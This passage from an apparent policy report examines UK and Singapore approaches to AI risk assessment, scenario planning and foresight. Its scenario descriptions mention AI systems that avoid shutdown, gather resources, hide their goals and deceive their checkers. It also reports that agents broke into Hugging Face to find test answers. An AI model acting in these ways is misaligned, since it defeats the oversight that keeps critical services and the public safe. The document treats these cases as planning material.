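Defenders of the matrix can reply that it sorts risks into rough groups and helps people discuss them, and was never meant to divide up money. There is some official support for this. The UK Government describes the common scale as a tool for comparing and visualising risks. Its *Factsheet2 National Security Risk Assessment*, on an early version of the assessment, says that "Higher priority does not automatically mean greater resources", because some capabilities cost more than others and some already had enough money.

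That reasoning is sound, and Cox would agree. Even a perfect ranking of risks does not show where money would do the most good. In the earlier example, one risk had 12 expected deaths and the other had 44. If the same budget could prevent 80% of the deaths from the first or 5% of those from the second, it would save more than nine lives if spent on the smaller risk and about two if spent on the larger. A minister also needs to know the cost and effect of each measure, which the matrix does not include.

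But officials have used the assessment to help set priorities. In the same factsheet, they wrote that the risks in the top band "drive a prioritisation of capabilities" and that the assessment had informed the Strategic Defence and Security Review. The Royal Academy of Engineering lists "the effective allocation of resources" among the purposes of the 2019 assessment. Departments and local planners were meant to consider the scores when deciding what to prepare for, though the scores may not set budgets by formula.

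According to the guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials coloured the matrix red, amber, yellow and green. Red risks were likely to need dedicated plans. Limited and moderate risks would get generic planning for common consequences. For serious but less likely risks, officials would judge which approach to take. A dedicated plan takes staff, training and exercises, so the colour affected how resources were allocated.

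When deciding whether to include a new risk, a steering group also considered where it would probably sit on the matrix and what that would mean for planning. The risk generally had to meet the likelihood threshold of 1 in 100,000, unless there was evidence that somebody had both the intent and the capability to carry out an attack. (The guide gives this threshold as 0.00001%, which is actually 1 in 10 million.) Officials could put a proposal "under review", outside the main assessment, because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". An AI scenario could easily have failed on those grounds, because it lacked both a record of past events and a human attacker.

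So the defence has to rest on how well the matrix sorts and communicates risks. It sorts well enough when risks are far apart, since nobody needs exact probabilities to see that a pandemic deserves more preparation than a ship stuck in a harbour. It sorts badly when one risk is more likely and the other more harmful, which is when officials most need help. The matrix is also easy to read and gives people from different departments something useful to argue about. But the government has described the same 5% to 25% band as both "highly unlikely" and "high", so readers can form opposite ideas of the same risk.

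The colour rule is the most worrying part for AI, if officials still use something like it. A scenario in which AI agents disrupt hospitals for three weeks might score 3 for impact. Under that rule, this score would have meant generic planning, with nobody assigned to stop the agents.

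## Planning with several AI futures instead of one score

A matrix score needs a probability, and for some AI risks no official could defend one. In 2023 the UK government asked experts when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. According to its report *Future risks of frontier AI*, their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, which cannot be sensibly averaged, and they also disagreed about what AGI meant. This is deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them.

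A planner can instead ask which decisions would work in several quite different futures. The British government's main tool for doing this with AI is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026. It describes five possible versions of the world in 2030, which the office hopes departments will use as a common starting point. The office did not estimate how likely any of them is.

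### How the office built five futures

The method dates from 2023, when the Government Office for Science wrote an earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), in time for the AI Safety Summit. That set came out only in April 2025. Staff first listed 27 important but uncertain things about the future of AI and grouped them under five headings. For each heading they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, such as a few large companies controlling access to AI models, or start-ups and open-source developers offering many of their own. Combining these outcomes gave 32 possible futures. Staff then compared each outcome with every other and threw out the futures whose parts did not fit together, a technique known as morphological analysis. That left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five.

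For the 2026 set, the office kept the method but rewrote the evidence. It also separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, because a reviewer could otherwise confuse the two. The set now has six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty, and what a 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
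| Capability: AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution: many companies and countries compete, and anyone can use the best models | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: systems act as intended, and misuse is less frequent and severe | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption: AI runs through the whole economy and acts with great freedom | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement: AI mostly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
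| Global cooperation: countries still compete but share standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A high score is good on some rows and bad on others, so the total of a column would be meaningless. Each scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome the office considers plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code, but organisations give it little freedom. AI share prices fall in 2028, which holds back British growth for a while. Defenders mostly keep up with attackers who use AI.

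AI is no more capable in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have almost caught up with proprietary ones. Chinese models are the default outside the United States and Europe. Attackers do better than defenders, with AI running cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems completely, and some of these systems have gathered resources, avoided shutdown and caused service outages.

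In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of the work a person could do remotely, but people still supervise most tasks. The economy is booming. Serious accidents earlier in the decade have pushed developers to make their systems safer and allied countries to agree on standards. Many workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, equally capable AI arrives in 2029, but the effects on jobs are much worse. Two American companies supply the systems that most people rely on. Firms replace office staff in large numbers, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and most of the profits go abroad. The systems are generally safe, but firms have built AI into payment systems and other critical infrastructure, so a cyber attack can do more damage.

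Take-Off starts with AI that speeds up AI research. From 2029 the best systems outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks, and the United States and China race to stay ahead. The leading system developed hidden goals during training, deceives the people checking it, and already controls critical systems.

Loss of control appears both in scenarios where AI progress slows and in those where it takes off, although the Chronic Risks Analysis had left it out a year earlier. Slower progress should not reassure emergency planners, because the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same capability score but very different security.

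The five scenarios omit one combination that matters for emergencies, a capability score of 3 or more with open access to the best models. The 2023 set had two such scenarios. The office merged one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, into Take-Off, where the main developers have stopped releasing open models. It reworked the other, AI "Wild West", as Open Frontier and lowered its capability score from 3 to 1. Yet the office also reports that an open-weight model now matches a closed one after about three months. A planner worried about powerful agents that no company can recall would have to write that scenario separately.

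Some findings appear in most or all of the five futures. AI keeps improving, routine office work becomes more automated, and adoption grows unevenly. The United States and China lead competing groups of countries. Serious harm is possible without any dramatic improvement in AI, and testing systems for safety gets harder as they become more capable. The office expects a few companies to dominate the most advanced AI, although in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete. A department can act on findings like these without deciding which future is coming.

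### How the 2023 set has aged

The earlier scenarios also look ahead to 2030, so it is too early to judge them fully. But the Government Office for Science listed several changes it expected in every future, along with some estimates by others, and these can be compared with what had happened by 2026.

| Expectation in 2023 | Position by mid-2026, according to the office |
|---|---|
| The best models keep getting more capable | Held. The software tasks that they complete about half the time grew from about 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 |
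| A few companies stay at or near the front | Mostly held, but the leaders now include Chinese companies, and open-weight models follow about three months behind |
| AI makes existing harms worse | Held. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work |
| High-quality text for training might run out as early as 2026 | Now later. The office says that public text may run out before 2030 |

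The scenarios were less accurate at the low end. In AI Disappoints, the lowest of the five, AI in 2030 still struggles with tasks that have many steps and usually needs close supervision. Models had already passed that point in software by early 2026. The office accepted this when it replaced the scenario with Slow Burn, explaining that AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

The office's whole range of scenarios has shifted toward more advanced AI in less than three years. At the top of the range, it had previously treated recursive self-improvement leading to superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030. In the new set, AI that rapidly improves itself is part of Take-Off, one of the five main scenarios.

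The UK government's Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario was closer to what happened. In it, autonomous agents pursue their goals at the expense of everything else and hijack data and computing power to reach them. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test. But the scenario placed such agents in the late 2020s and expected them to come from open-source developers, whereas these came from a leading company's unreleased model. The scenario would have helped a department that used it to prepare for the behaviour, but not one that prepared only to regulate open-source developers.

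The scenarios also included a possibility that the expert consensus missed. In 2023 the experts suggested Amazon and Apple as likely newcomers among the leading developers, and mostly thought that open-source models would not catch up. In the AI "Wild West" scenario, authoritarian states released some of the most advanced models. China has since become the leader in open-weight models, and a list of the most likely competitors would not have prepared anyone for that.

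### How low and how high the range should go

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, sets out four scenarios, ranging from AI progress that stalls to progress that accelerates. The scenarios draw on a review of recent trends and the main uncertainties about AI progress. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, they also draw on expert insight and a trial version of the OECD's indicators of AI capability.

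The British set has no scenario in which AI progress stalls, which is understandable after what happened to AI Disappoints. But a stall from 2026 would be different, because the world would still have systems that can break into companies. Including this scenario would show which preparations are worth paying for even if AI never improves again. The OECD paper concentrates on how fast AI progresses, but the contrast between Slow Burn and Open Frontier shows that speed alone leaves much undecided for an emergency planner.

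The two sets cover much of the same range, but they are not fully independent evidence. The OECD paper's first author, Hamish Hobbs, is also one of the outside experts the Government Office for Science thanks for advice or review.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures. It too uses morphological analysis. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop on AI and national security co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister.

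### Testing three options against five futures

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In the first, backcasting, officials start from the future they want and work backward to the steps that could lead to it. In the second, they test a plan against shocks, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. The office's example is a set of safety checks that proves inadequate because nobody can test a very general system for every use. In the third, the stress test, they put each policy through all five scenarios to find out where it works, where it fails and what would have to change.

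Suppose the government can afford only one of three ways to protect hospitals, banks and water companies from an AI emergency. It could install AI agents that defend their networks and act without human approval. It could sign agreements with AI developers to trace and suspend a model on request. Or it could pay for staff to practise working without AI for three weeks. The scores below are illustrative judgements based on the office's descriptions. They run from +2 (helps a lot) to −2 (does serious harm) and take cost into account.

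| | Automated defence | Developer agreements | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | +1: finds flaws well but sometimes deletes the wrong files | +1: a few large companies still matter most | +1: cheap, because staff still know the work |
| Open Frontier | −1: attackers move faster and can hijack the agents | 0: nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded | +2: attacks on services are frequent |
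| Augmented Growth | +2: systems act as intended and stop most large attacks | +1: shared standards make agreements easier to enforce | 0: expensive, and large attacks rarely succeed |
| Transformation Economy | +1: works as long as American suppliers keep selling | +1: two companies cover most users, but Britain has little influence over them | +1: valuable, but few trained staff remain |
| Take-Off | −2: gives critical systems to an AI that hides its goals | 0: the developer does not know that anything is wrong | +1: does not rely on the AI or its developer |
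| Lowest score | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest gap to the best option in any one future | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Automated defence is the best choice in Augmented Growth, but it is the worst across the whole set of futures because it has the lowest single score and could leave an official three points behind the best option in either Open Frontier or Take-Off. Other officials would score some of these cells differently. But even if both its negative scores were a point higher, it would still be the only option that does harm in any future.

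Adding up each column, which gives 1, 3 and 5, treats the five futures as equally likely and so brings back the probabilities that the exercise was supposed to avoid. It is more useful to work out how likely Augmented Growth would have to be for automated defence to score highest. If the other four futures share the remaining probability equally, it would have to be more than about 43% likely. A minister who prefers automated defence can then be asked whether they believe Augmented Growth is that likely.

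The test also helps officials improve the options. They could let AI look for weaknesses but require a person to approve any change to a hospital's network. That would slow the work somewhat in Augmented Growth and avoid many of the accidents in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It would help less in Take-Off, where people approve almost everything because they struggle to understand what the AI proposes.

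Even officials who expect to want automated defence later have a reason to start with manual fallback. It is easy to set up while people still know how to do the work, but very hard to rebuild once their employer has replaced them.

### Preparing for effects whatever the cause

Manual fallback does well partly because it assumes little about what has gone wrong. Common-consequence planning applies the same idea across the whole register. In the 2026 guide, the UK Government promises to prepare for shared effects "regardless of their cause". It also keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for any emergency. In a national power cut, for example, the water, sewage, fuel and communications networks would fail quickly. The guide advises organisations to keep working backup generators at critical sites and to check which of their suppliers need constant power.

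Much of this would help in an AI emergency too. A hospital that cannot open its patient records needs paper forms and extra staff, whatever the reason. But a backup generator works because it does not depend on the grid, and an organisation may have no such independent backup for an AI model. It could keep a second model from another developer, but that would be hard in Transformation Economy, where most users depend on the same two suppliers. The emergency plan may also need AI, for instance if a council uses the failed model to sort calls from the public or to work out who needs help first. Planners can check for this in advance by going through the plan and noting which steps need a model and who supplies it.

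A harder problem is that the cause of an emergency may still be active during the response. The escaped systems in Open Frontier keep gathering resources and spreading, whereas a flood recedes whatever the emergency services do, so they can concentrate on the people it has harmed. If a hospital reconnects its computers while agents are still inside the network, the agents regain access. Responders would have to contain them before restoring the service, but a generic recovery plan might call for restoring it as fast as possible. Pandemics also keep spreading during the response, which is why the UK Covid-19 Inquiry objected to plans that dealt with illness but neglected its spread.

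A common-consequence plan for AI therefore needs an agreed test for when it is safe to reconnect, as well as someone who can trace and stop the agents.

### Signs that one future is arriving

The Government Office for Science also tells planners to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would have to measure. An early-warning indicator is a measurement with a threshold that officials choose beforehand. It is most useful when they have also agreed who will act, and how, once it crosses the threshold. The office's evidence and scenarios contain enough figures to sketch a few indicators.

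| Indicator | Position in the office's evidence | Change to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an open-weight model matches a closed one | About 3 months | Close to zero suggests Open Frontier; about 18 months suggests Transformation Economy |
| Share of firms that use AI | About 1 in 4 | About half suggests Augmented Growth; most firms suggests Transformation Economy or Take-Off |
| Companies at the front | Several American and Chinese developers | Two dominant American companies suggest Transformation Economy |
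| Length of software task that AI can complete | About 12 hours, half the time | A month or longer suggests that progress has not slowed |

The last of these is hard to interpret, although it looks the most objective. The office reports that task length went from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, doubling about every three months. It also cites studies published in 2025 that found a doubling time of about seven months. A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach it in early 2027 at the faster pace and in spring 2028 at the slower one. If AI reached it in early 2027, one official could call that a take-off and another the existing trend, so they should agree on which pace counts as the trend before the result comes in. The office also warns that these METR tests cover structured work such as programming and are less informative about messier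 jobs.

Capability indicators may give warning too late. Progress slows only after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and the decisive abilities arrive from 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. An official who tracks only capability could see much the same thing in all five futures until 2028, and then have only a year or two to respond.

Indicators can also give false alarms. Visits to the ChatGPT website fell for three months in a row between May and August 2023, as the office noted in its earlier set of scenarios. That looked like the beginning of the AI Disappoints scenario, but by October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

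The most dangerous future might raise no alarm. In Take-Off, the incidents look unrelated and the repairs seem to work, because the AI system is hiding its goals. A low number of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety. It would be better to measure something that people decide, such as how many critical systems an AI can change without approval. The AI Security Institute did something similar when it classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. It found that new interfaces in finance increasingly allowed AI to carry out actions such as transferring assets.

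Officials also need to decide when an indicator should lead them to rewrite the scenarios themselves. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which covers the next 36 months, has a chapter on what should trigger an update and how often to make one.

### Whether scenarios let officials avoid a decision

Scenarios are often criticised because they commit nobody and can hardly be proved wrong, and this criticism seems to fit this set well. The office says that the futures overlap, that one may turn into another, and that the real one will contain elements of each, so almost anything that happens will resemble something in the set. The choice of scenarios is also partly subjective. The Centre for Future Generations says that it does not present its own mix of structured tools and expert judgement as a method that others could repeat everywhere.

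The objection is right about the overlap, but scenarios can still be wrong. A set of scenarios is wrong if events fall outside its range, and AI Disappoints shows that people can find this out. Individual scenarios also contain claims that can turn out false, such as a slowdown after 2028. And in the stress test above, anyone who chooses automated defence is committed to thinking Augmented Growth fairly likely.

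A single forecast would not necessarily be better either. In 2023 the UK government found that numerical forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and work better alongside other kinds of judgement. Officials can use scenarios and rough probabilities together, as long as they say where the probabilities came from.

Another worry is that readers will plan for the future they like. In 2023 the office left out any mostly pleasant scenario because most of the experts it spoke to thought only government action would bring one about. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The set is fairer as a result, but it also gives a department an official scenario in which the economy booms and the systems are mostly secure. None of the five scenarios includes new action by the UK government, so a minister can dismiss the unpleasant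 ones by saying the government would never let them happen.

The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, adapted the scenarios to test its own strategies and used three of the five: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health system would use, govern and benefit from it. Its selection included Take-Off, which is not a comfortable scenario, but left out Open Frontier, in which hostile actors often disrupt critical infrastructure and some AI systems escape control. That omission may be reasonable for a long-term strategy, but a hospital's emergency planner would want to include Open Frontier. The simplest safeguard is to test every option against all five scenarios before approving it.

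There is less evidence that the scenarios change decisions. The office says that departments have used them widely and regularly ask for them, which shows demand. It also says that staff working with the health department used interviews with clinicians, regulators and academics to refine the scenarios, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result. Departments could easily collect better evidence by recording which option they prefer before and after each stress test. If their preference almost never changes, the exercise is probably not worth officials' time.

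## Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures and other government foresight units

Singapore's government has used scenarios for more than thirty years, so it should have better evidence than Britain about whether they change decisions. Its Centre for Strategic Futures works inside the Prime Minister's Office and has discussed AI with officials since 2016. The Centre has published a good deal about how it produces ideas and shares them across government, but it is much harder to find out what ministers have done with them.

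### Where the Centre sits and what it makes

The Centre for Strategic Futures grew out of the Scenario Planning Office, which the government renamed the Strategic Policy Office in 2003 because foresight and strategy had become more closely linked. On 1 July 2015 the Centre moved into a new Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office. The head of the civil service leads the group, which identifies priorities for the whole government and helps agencies with issues that involve several ministries, such as population and climate change.

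Charlene Han directs both futures and strategic planning. Her planning team coordinates efforts to identify national priorities and aligns the ministries' work with them. An analyst who thinks the government has overlooked something about AI can therefore raise it with an official who also helps set the agenda. Staff at the Centre for Strategic Futures wrote in the tenth-anniversary issue of its publication *Foresight* (2019) that the 2015 move had connected them to the government-wide planning cycle and made it easier to turn foresight into decisions.

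The Centre for Strategic Futures has a small team. The 2019 issue introduced 12 staff, and 14 people signed the season's greetings (Centre for Strategic Futures, 2025), although neither is an official headcount. The 2019 team included former teachers, a librarian, a biologist and a poet, but none of their profiles mentioned a background in AI research. Such a team may be good at questioning assumptions, but it probably has to get most of its technical knowledge of AI from outside. The Centre's fellows include the historian Adam Tooze, the science fiction writer Ken Liu and Peter Schwartz, chief futures officer at the software company Salesforce.

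The Centre's largest product is its national scenarios. The last exercise with a public date ended in 2016 and seems to have looked ahead to 2035. In 2021 the Centre made a deck of cards, a lighter product, about the forces that could shape the country by 2040. According to the Centre's *Driving Forces Cards* (2022), the deck has 17 driving forces and five "wildcards", surprising events that would have sweeping effects. Staff find driving forces by interviewing people several times and grouping what they hear. They then separate the forces likely to stay predictable from those that could develop in several ways. A ministry can use the deck at a team retreat to test a policy or decide what to research next.

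Between these larger exercises, staff scan for emerging issues and discuss them with the agencies they would affect. They did this informally until 2016, when they turned it into a regular process called Emerging Strategic Issues. They research the issues with the greatest strategic impact in more depth. The Centre also trains officials at the Civil Service College and runs the Futures Sandbox, a meeting every two months for people who do foresight in different agencies.

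Several ministries now have their own futures teams. The one with the clearest connection to AI is in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. It works with the ministry's National AI Group to produce a newsletter every two weeks on new technology and what it could mean for government. According to *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook the Centre for Strategic Futures published in 2026, each issue covers three or four related developments and takes a few hours to write. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1, the team published an issue on open-source software within days, which would be too fast for a national scenario exercise.

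### The risk process is harder to see

Singapore has also run a programme called Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning. The National Security Coordination Secretariat hosted the third international symposium of that name in March 2010, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *SFG Interaction with the Singapore Government* (2010). The Pardee Center (2013), which hosted officials from the Prime Minister's Office at Boston University in October 2013, listed different people as the heads of the Centre for Strategic Futures and the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning Solutions Centre.

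Foresight and risk management across the whole government were separate jobs, but for a time one office did both. The World Economic Forum's *Jill Wong*, a profile of a director of the Strategic Policy Office, lists both among the office's responsibilities. The profile is undated, but it must describe the years between 2009, when the government set up the Centre, and 2015, when the Centre moved.

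| Part of the system | What it does | Latest public date for it |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Strategic Futures | Research, training and early warning of overlooked issues | 2026 |
| National scenarios | Several futures for the whole country | 2016 |
| Futures teams in ministries | Foresight on one policy area | 2026 |
| Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning | Search for threats, with a security origin | 2013 |
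| Whole-of-government risk management | Coordination of risks across ministries | Between 2009 and 2015 |

Singapore may still run both risk programmes much as before, since governments often keep such work secret. The public record does not show who in Singapore would be responsible for an AI emergency or how officials have scored the risk of one. In Britain, an outsider can look up which department is responsible for flood risk, and can at least ask a minister where AI sits in the register.

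In slides from September 2025, Terrence Ho (2025) lists three criteria the Centre uses to choose what to study: likelihood, impact on Singapore, and "institutional surprise". The last means how far an issue would catch agencies off guard despite their existing safeguards.

This criterion could change the ranking of AI risks. Suppose officials give the same likelihood and impact to a wave of deepfake fraud and to AI agents breaking into a hospital supplier without anyone's instruction. The police and banks already work on fraud, so another wave would surprise them less. Few agencies have a plan for the break-in, so it would rank higher. The Royal Academy of Engineering's proposal to score preparedness has a similar effect, but it is meant to guide emergency planning, whereas the Centre uses its criterion to decide where to send its researchers.

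An institution has to judge what would surprise it, which is difficult because officials can rate how surprising an event would be only if someone has already described it to them. That is a good reason for the Centre to spend so much time with outsiders.

### AI in the Centre's work since 2016

The Centre for Strategic Futures began a series of conversations on the ethics and governance of AI in 2016. Its *Foresight* (2017) included an article called "Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?" At the Centre's conference that year, participants were anxious about technological change and generally agreed that nobody had explored its effects on society well enough.

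The most ambitious event was a three-day workshop on risk and AI in September 2018. The Centre held it with two research centres at the University of Cambridge: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats to human survival, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Officials, academics and people from industry discussed subjects that many governments took up only after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

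Some workshop participants worried about artificial general intelligence that pursued a goal so single-mindedly that it ignored everything else. One participant suggested raising such systems like children for about 15 years before letting them act on their own. Participants also heard that talk of a race between countries could lead developers to neglect safety. Another participant feared "tech colonialism", in which countries with weak AI industries come to depend on the United States and China.

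The participants also thought ordinary risk assessment might miss such problems, because a likelihood-impact framework could misjudge the likelihood of something without precedent. Their example was a terrorist attack, which Singapore had not suffered in recent years. One answer was to keep more staff, money and attention in reserve than an efficient organisation would. The government could then treat its national risks like an investment portfolio, funding a range of preparations knowing that it would never need some of them. Like common-consequence planning, this does not depend on knowing which emergency will come. A finance ministry would still have to decide how much reserve is enough, and the workshop's report gives no guidance on that.

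The report has other weaknesses as evidence of what the government thought. It summarises the views of unnamed participants who disagreed with each other. Three staff members wrote it, and they noticed that participants tended to discuss the technology of 2018 when they talked about AI's effects on people and society. One panellist argued that developers would have to understand the human brain before they could build human-like intelligence, but AI systems have since become far more general without that understanding.

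Later public work focuses more on jobs, trust and inequality. In January 2025, the Civil Service College's journal, ETHOS, published three scenarios by Liana Tang, who had been the Centre's deputy head in 2019 and had since moved to the government's Smart Nation Strategy Office. In *AI, Technology & Singapore* (2025), she treated AI as something that would speed up changes in the economy, the information people rely on, and competition between great powers.

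In the first scenario, "People Interrupted", lawyers, brokers and consultants lose their jobs or take pay cuts. Retraining is too slow for most of them, and the Treasury cannot work out whom to help because employers hide what they are doing. Trust in government falls to a record low. In "Zero Trust", a father rushing home after a deepfake kidnapping call runs over his daughter. Singaporeans retreat to a protected part of the internet that admits only accredited organisations, but a convincing false report still causes a run on a major bank. In "Tribal World", the United States and China separate their technology industries. Cloud companies restrict unaligned countries' access to their services, which causes problems for large organisations in Singapore, including the government.

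These scenarios are more specific to their country than most about AI, and each ends with policy questions a ministry could work on. An emergency planner could use the bank run and the loss of cloud services almost unchanged. But the harm comes from employers, criminals and foreign governments. The scenarios briefly mention malfunctioning delivery robots and cars that hackers may have taken over, but no AI system escapes its operators. Loss of control, which worried some people in 2018, had largely dropped out as a subject.

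In 2025 the Civil Service College ran an exercise called Preposterous Futures. Staff started from five strategic questions about AI and wrote four deliberately extreme futures for public service training, including one in which AI systems look after public memory. They built a chatbot for each future so that senior managers could ask about daily life there. The Centre reports that the extreme stories helped people question their assumptions and that invented characters let them raise ideas they might otherwise have kept to themselves, but it does not report any changes at the college.

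In the 2026 handbook, the Centre's pages on AI mostly advise foresight staff on how to use it, for example to summarise documents or find weaknesses in an argument. The Centre warns that careless use could erode people's own skills. It also tells readers to treat AI as a subject of foresight in its own right, and says that everything it has written about AI may soon be out of date. Because the handbook is about methods, its emphasis on using AI is little evidence of what the Centre researches. The Centre's public event that year had the theme "K-shaped world", according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Futures Conversation 2026* (2026). A K-shaped economy is one in which some people pull ahead while others fall behind.

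The Centre also writes research papers and holds closed discussions for officials. Ministers may have read much about loss of control of AI that the public has not seen.

### Looking for a decision that foresight changed

In the handbook, the Centre for Strategic Futures writes that findings from futures projects feed into long-term masterplans and policy reviews, and that scenario exercises test whether current strategies still work. It names no specific masterplan or review there. OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, goes further and says the Centre has "a key role in overall strategy" across the government, but it also gives no example.

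In his foreword to the 2019 issue, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, credited the foresight of Singapore's leaders for large projects such as land reclamation, the country's water supply and the move of its airport to Changi. Changi opened in 1981, before the Ministry of Defence had tried scenario planning, so although the airport is good evidence that Singapore's leaders planned far ahead, it is not evidence that a foresight unit helped them.

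The most obvious place to look for the Centre's influence on AI policy would be the national AI strategy, the second version of which Singapore published in December 2023. In the OECD's database of AI policies, the government attributes the new version to recent breakthroughs that had made AI more powerful and accessible and had raised concerns about safety and security. These reasons were widely known after the release of ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the Centre influenced the strategy.

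In February 2026 the government created a National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, and in May it updated the strategy. In her foreword to the update (Singapore government, 2026), Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, writes that the new priorities reflect what officials learned from carrying out the 2023 strategy and support the council's greater ambitions. Neither her foreword nor the introduction mentions the Centre or any scenarios. The government does say that in 2023 it expected fast change and committed to reviewing its actions as AI developed. A foresight unit would recommend such reviews, but most competent planners would too, so the commitment is weak evidence of the Centre's influence.

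The update's introduction warns of "K-shaped outcomes", and the Centre chose nearly the same phrase for its 2026 event. Either the Centre or the strategy may have influenced the other, or both may have borrowed a term that economists had used for years.

The invented word "digireal" is a better clue. In 2021 the Centre for Strategic Futures used it for one of the themes that connect its 17 driving forces, the growing importance of the digital domain. It reappears in Tang's "Zero Trust" scenario, after she moved to the Smart Nation Strategy Office, whose futures team works closely with the National AI Group. The Centre's people and ideas have therefore reached officials who work on AI policy, though what those officials did with them is unknown.

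The most specific consequence on record is a single meeting. After the digital ministry's newsletter featured LionGuard, a tool the Government Technology Agency had built to detect harmful content, a senior leader in the ministry invited its developers to present their work. This was useful, but far from a change in national policy. There also appears to be no public account connecting the Centre's work to Singapore's AI safety institute.

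The link between the Centre's work and Singapore's AI decisions is at present an inference. Foresight may influence policy without leaving a public trace, because cabinet papers are secret and an official who changes her mind in a workshop may write a better policy two years later without mentioning the workshop. But the public record would look much the same if the workshops had no effect.

The Centre already has most of what it would need to give better evidence of its influence. Its checklist for new projects covers which decisions a project will inform, who will use the results and, later, whether the project is achieving its aims. If staff published some of the answers after a few years, outsiders could compare them with what the government did. The AI strategy also offers a simple test. More than 73,000 public officers use Pair, the government's AI assistant, every month. If officials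 had read "Tribal World" and then paid for a way to keep working without foreign cloud services, a record of that decision would be more convincing than a general claim of influence.

In December 2025, 16 years after the Centre for Strategic Futures opened, its staff named "connecting foresight with strategy" as one of the year's main efforts, which suggests they know the connection needs work.

### What gets foresight used

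A foresight unit is more easily heard when it is close to the head of government. ETHOS's *New Capabilities in Strategic Leadership* (2012) reports that in 2010 a group working on reform of American national security wanted this for the United States and recommended a centre for strategic analysis in the Executive Office of the President, where staff could develop and test long-term strategies. From 1997 to 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which serves the intelligence agencies as well as the White House, produced the main American foresight report, *Global Trends*.

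A foresight unit that works close to a head of government risks spending its time on immediate crises. Singapore tried to prevent this by giving the Centre for Strategic Futures a freedom that most offices near a prime minister lack. Its publication *Foresight* (2014) describes the Centre as free to study important issues even when nobody considers them urgent. Loss of control of AI was one such issue in 2018.

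Access does not oblige anyone to respond, however. Finland deals with this through parliament. Once each electoral term, the government submits a report on the future, and a standing Committee for the Future examines it and prepares parliament's reply. If a report neglected AI, members of other parties would have a regular chance to object. The committee does not normally handle bills or the budget, so it can demand an explanation more easily than it can secure funding.

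A foresight unit can also specify which departments should act on its findings, as Britain's Government Office for Science did in *Future of the Sea* (2018), a case study in Singapore's handbook. The office commissioned 11 expert reviews, consulted businesses and coastal communities, and made 20 recommendations, each addressed to the relevant departments. Anyone can therefore ask the transport department what it did about its share. Neither the office's AI scenarios nor Tang's include a list of recommendations addressed to departments.

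In *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), the Canadian federal unit Policy Horizons Canada presented 35 events that could disrupt the country. It asked people inside and outside government how likely each was, how much harm it would do and how soon it might happen. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" was in the top ten for likelihood and impact combined, and a world in which people cannot tell what is true ranked first. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has published no comparable ranking, so the Canadian list is easier to dispute. But the list records opinions, and no department had to respond to it, so a minister could find it interesting and do nothing.

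Timing matters because a good idea that arrives after the budget is set has to wait a year. Singapore considers scenarios during its annual planning and budget cycle. The European Commission, which began publishing strategic foresight reports in 2020, intends them to inform its yearly work programme. American officials timed *Global Trends* for the start of a presidential term, when a new administration was still choosing its priorities. Four years between reports is too long for AI, and even an annual cycle can be slow. A short newsletter or a standing meeting with the planning team is most useful when the annual cycle is too slow.

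Foresight staff also need some protection when they describe futures that political leaders dislike. A unit in the leader's own office gets attention because of where it sits, but the leader can also close it or stop giving it work. The Centre's cards carry a partial safeguard, a note that the views in them may not be those of the Centre or the government. Finland's parliamentary committee has stronger protection because its existence does not depend on the prime minister's approval.

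### Whether Singapore is a good model

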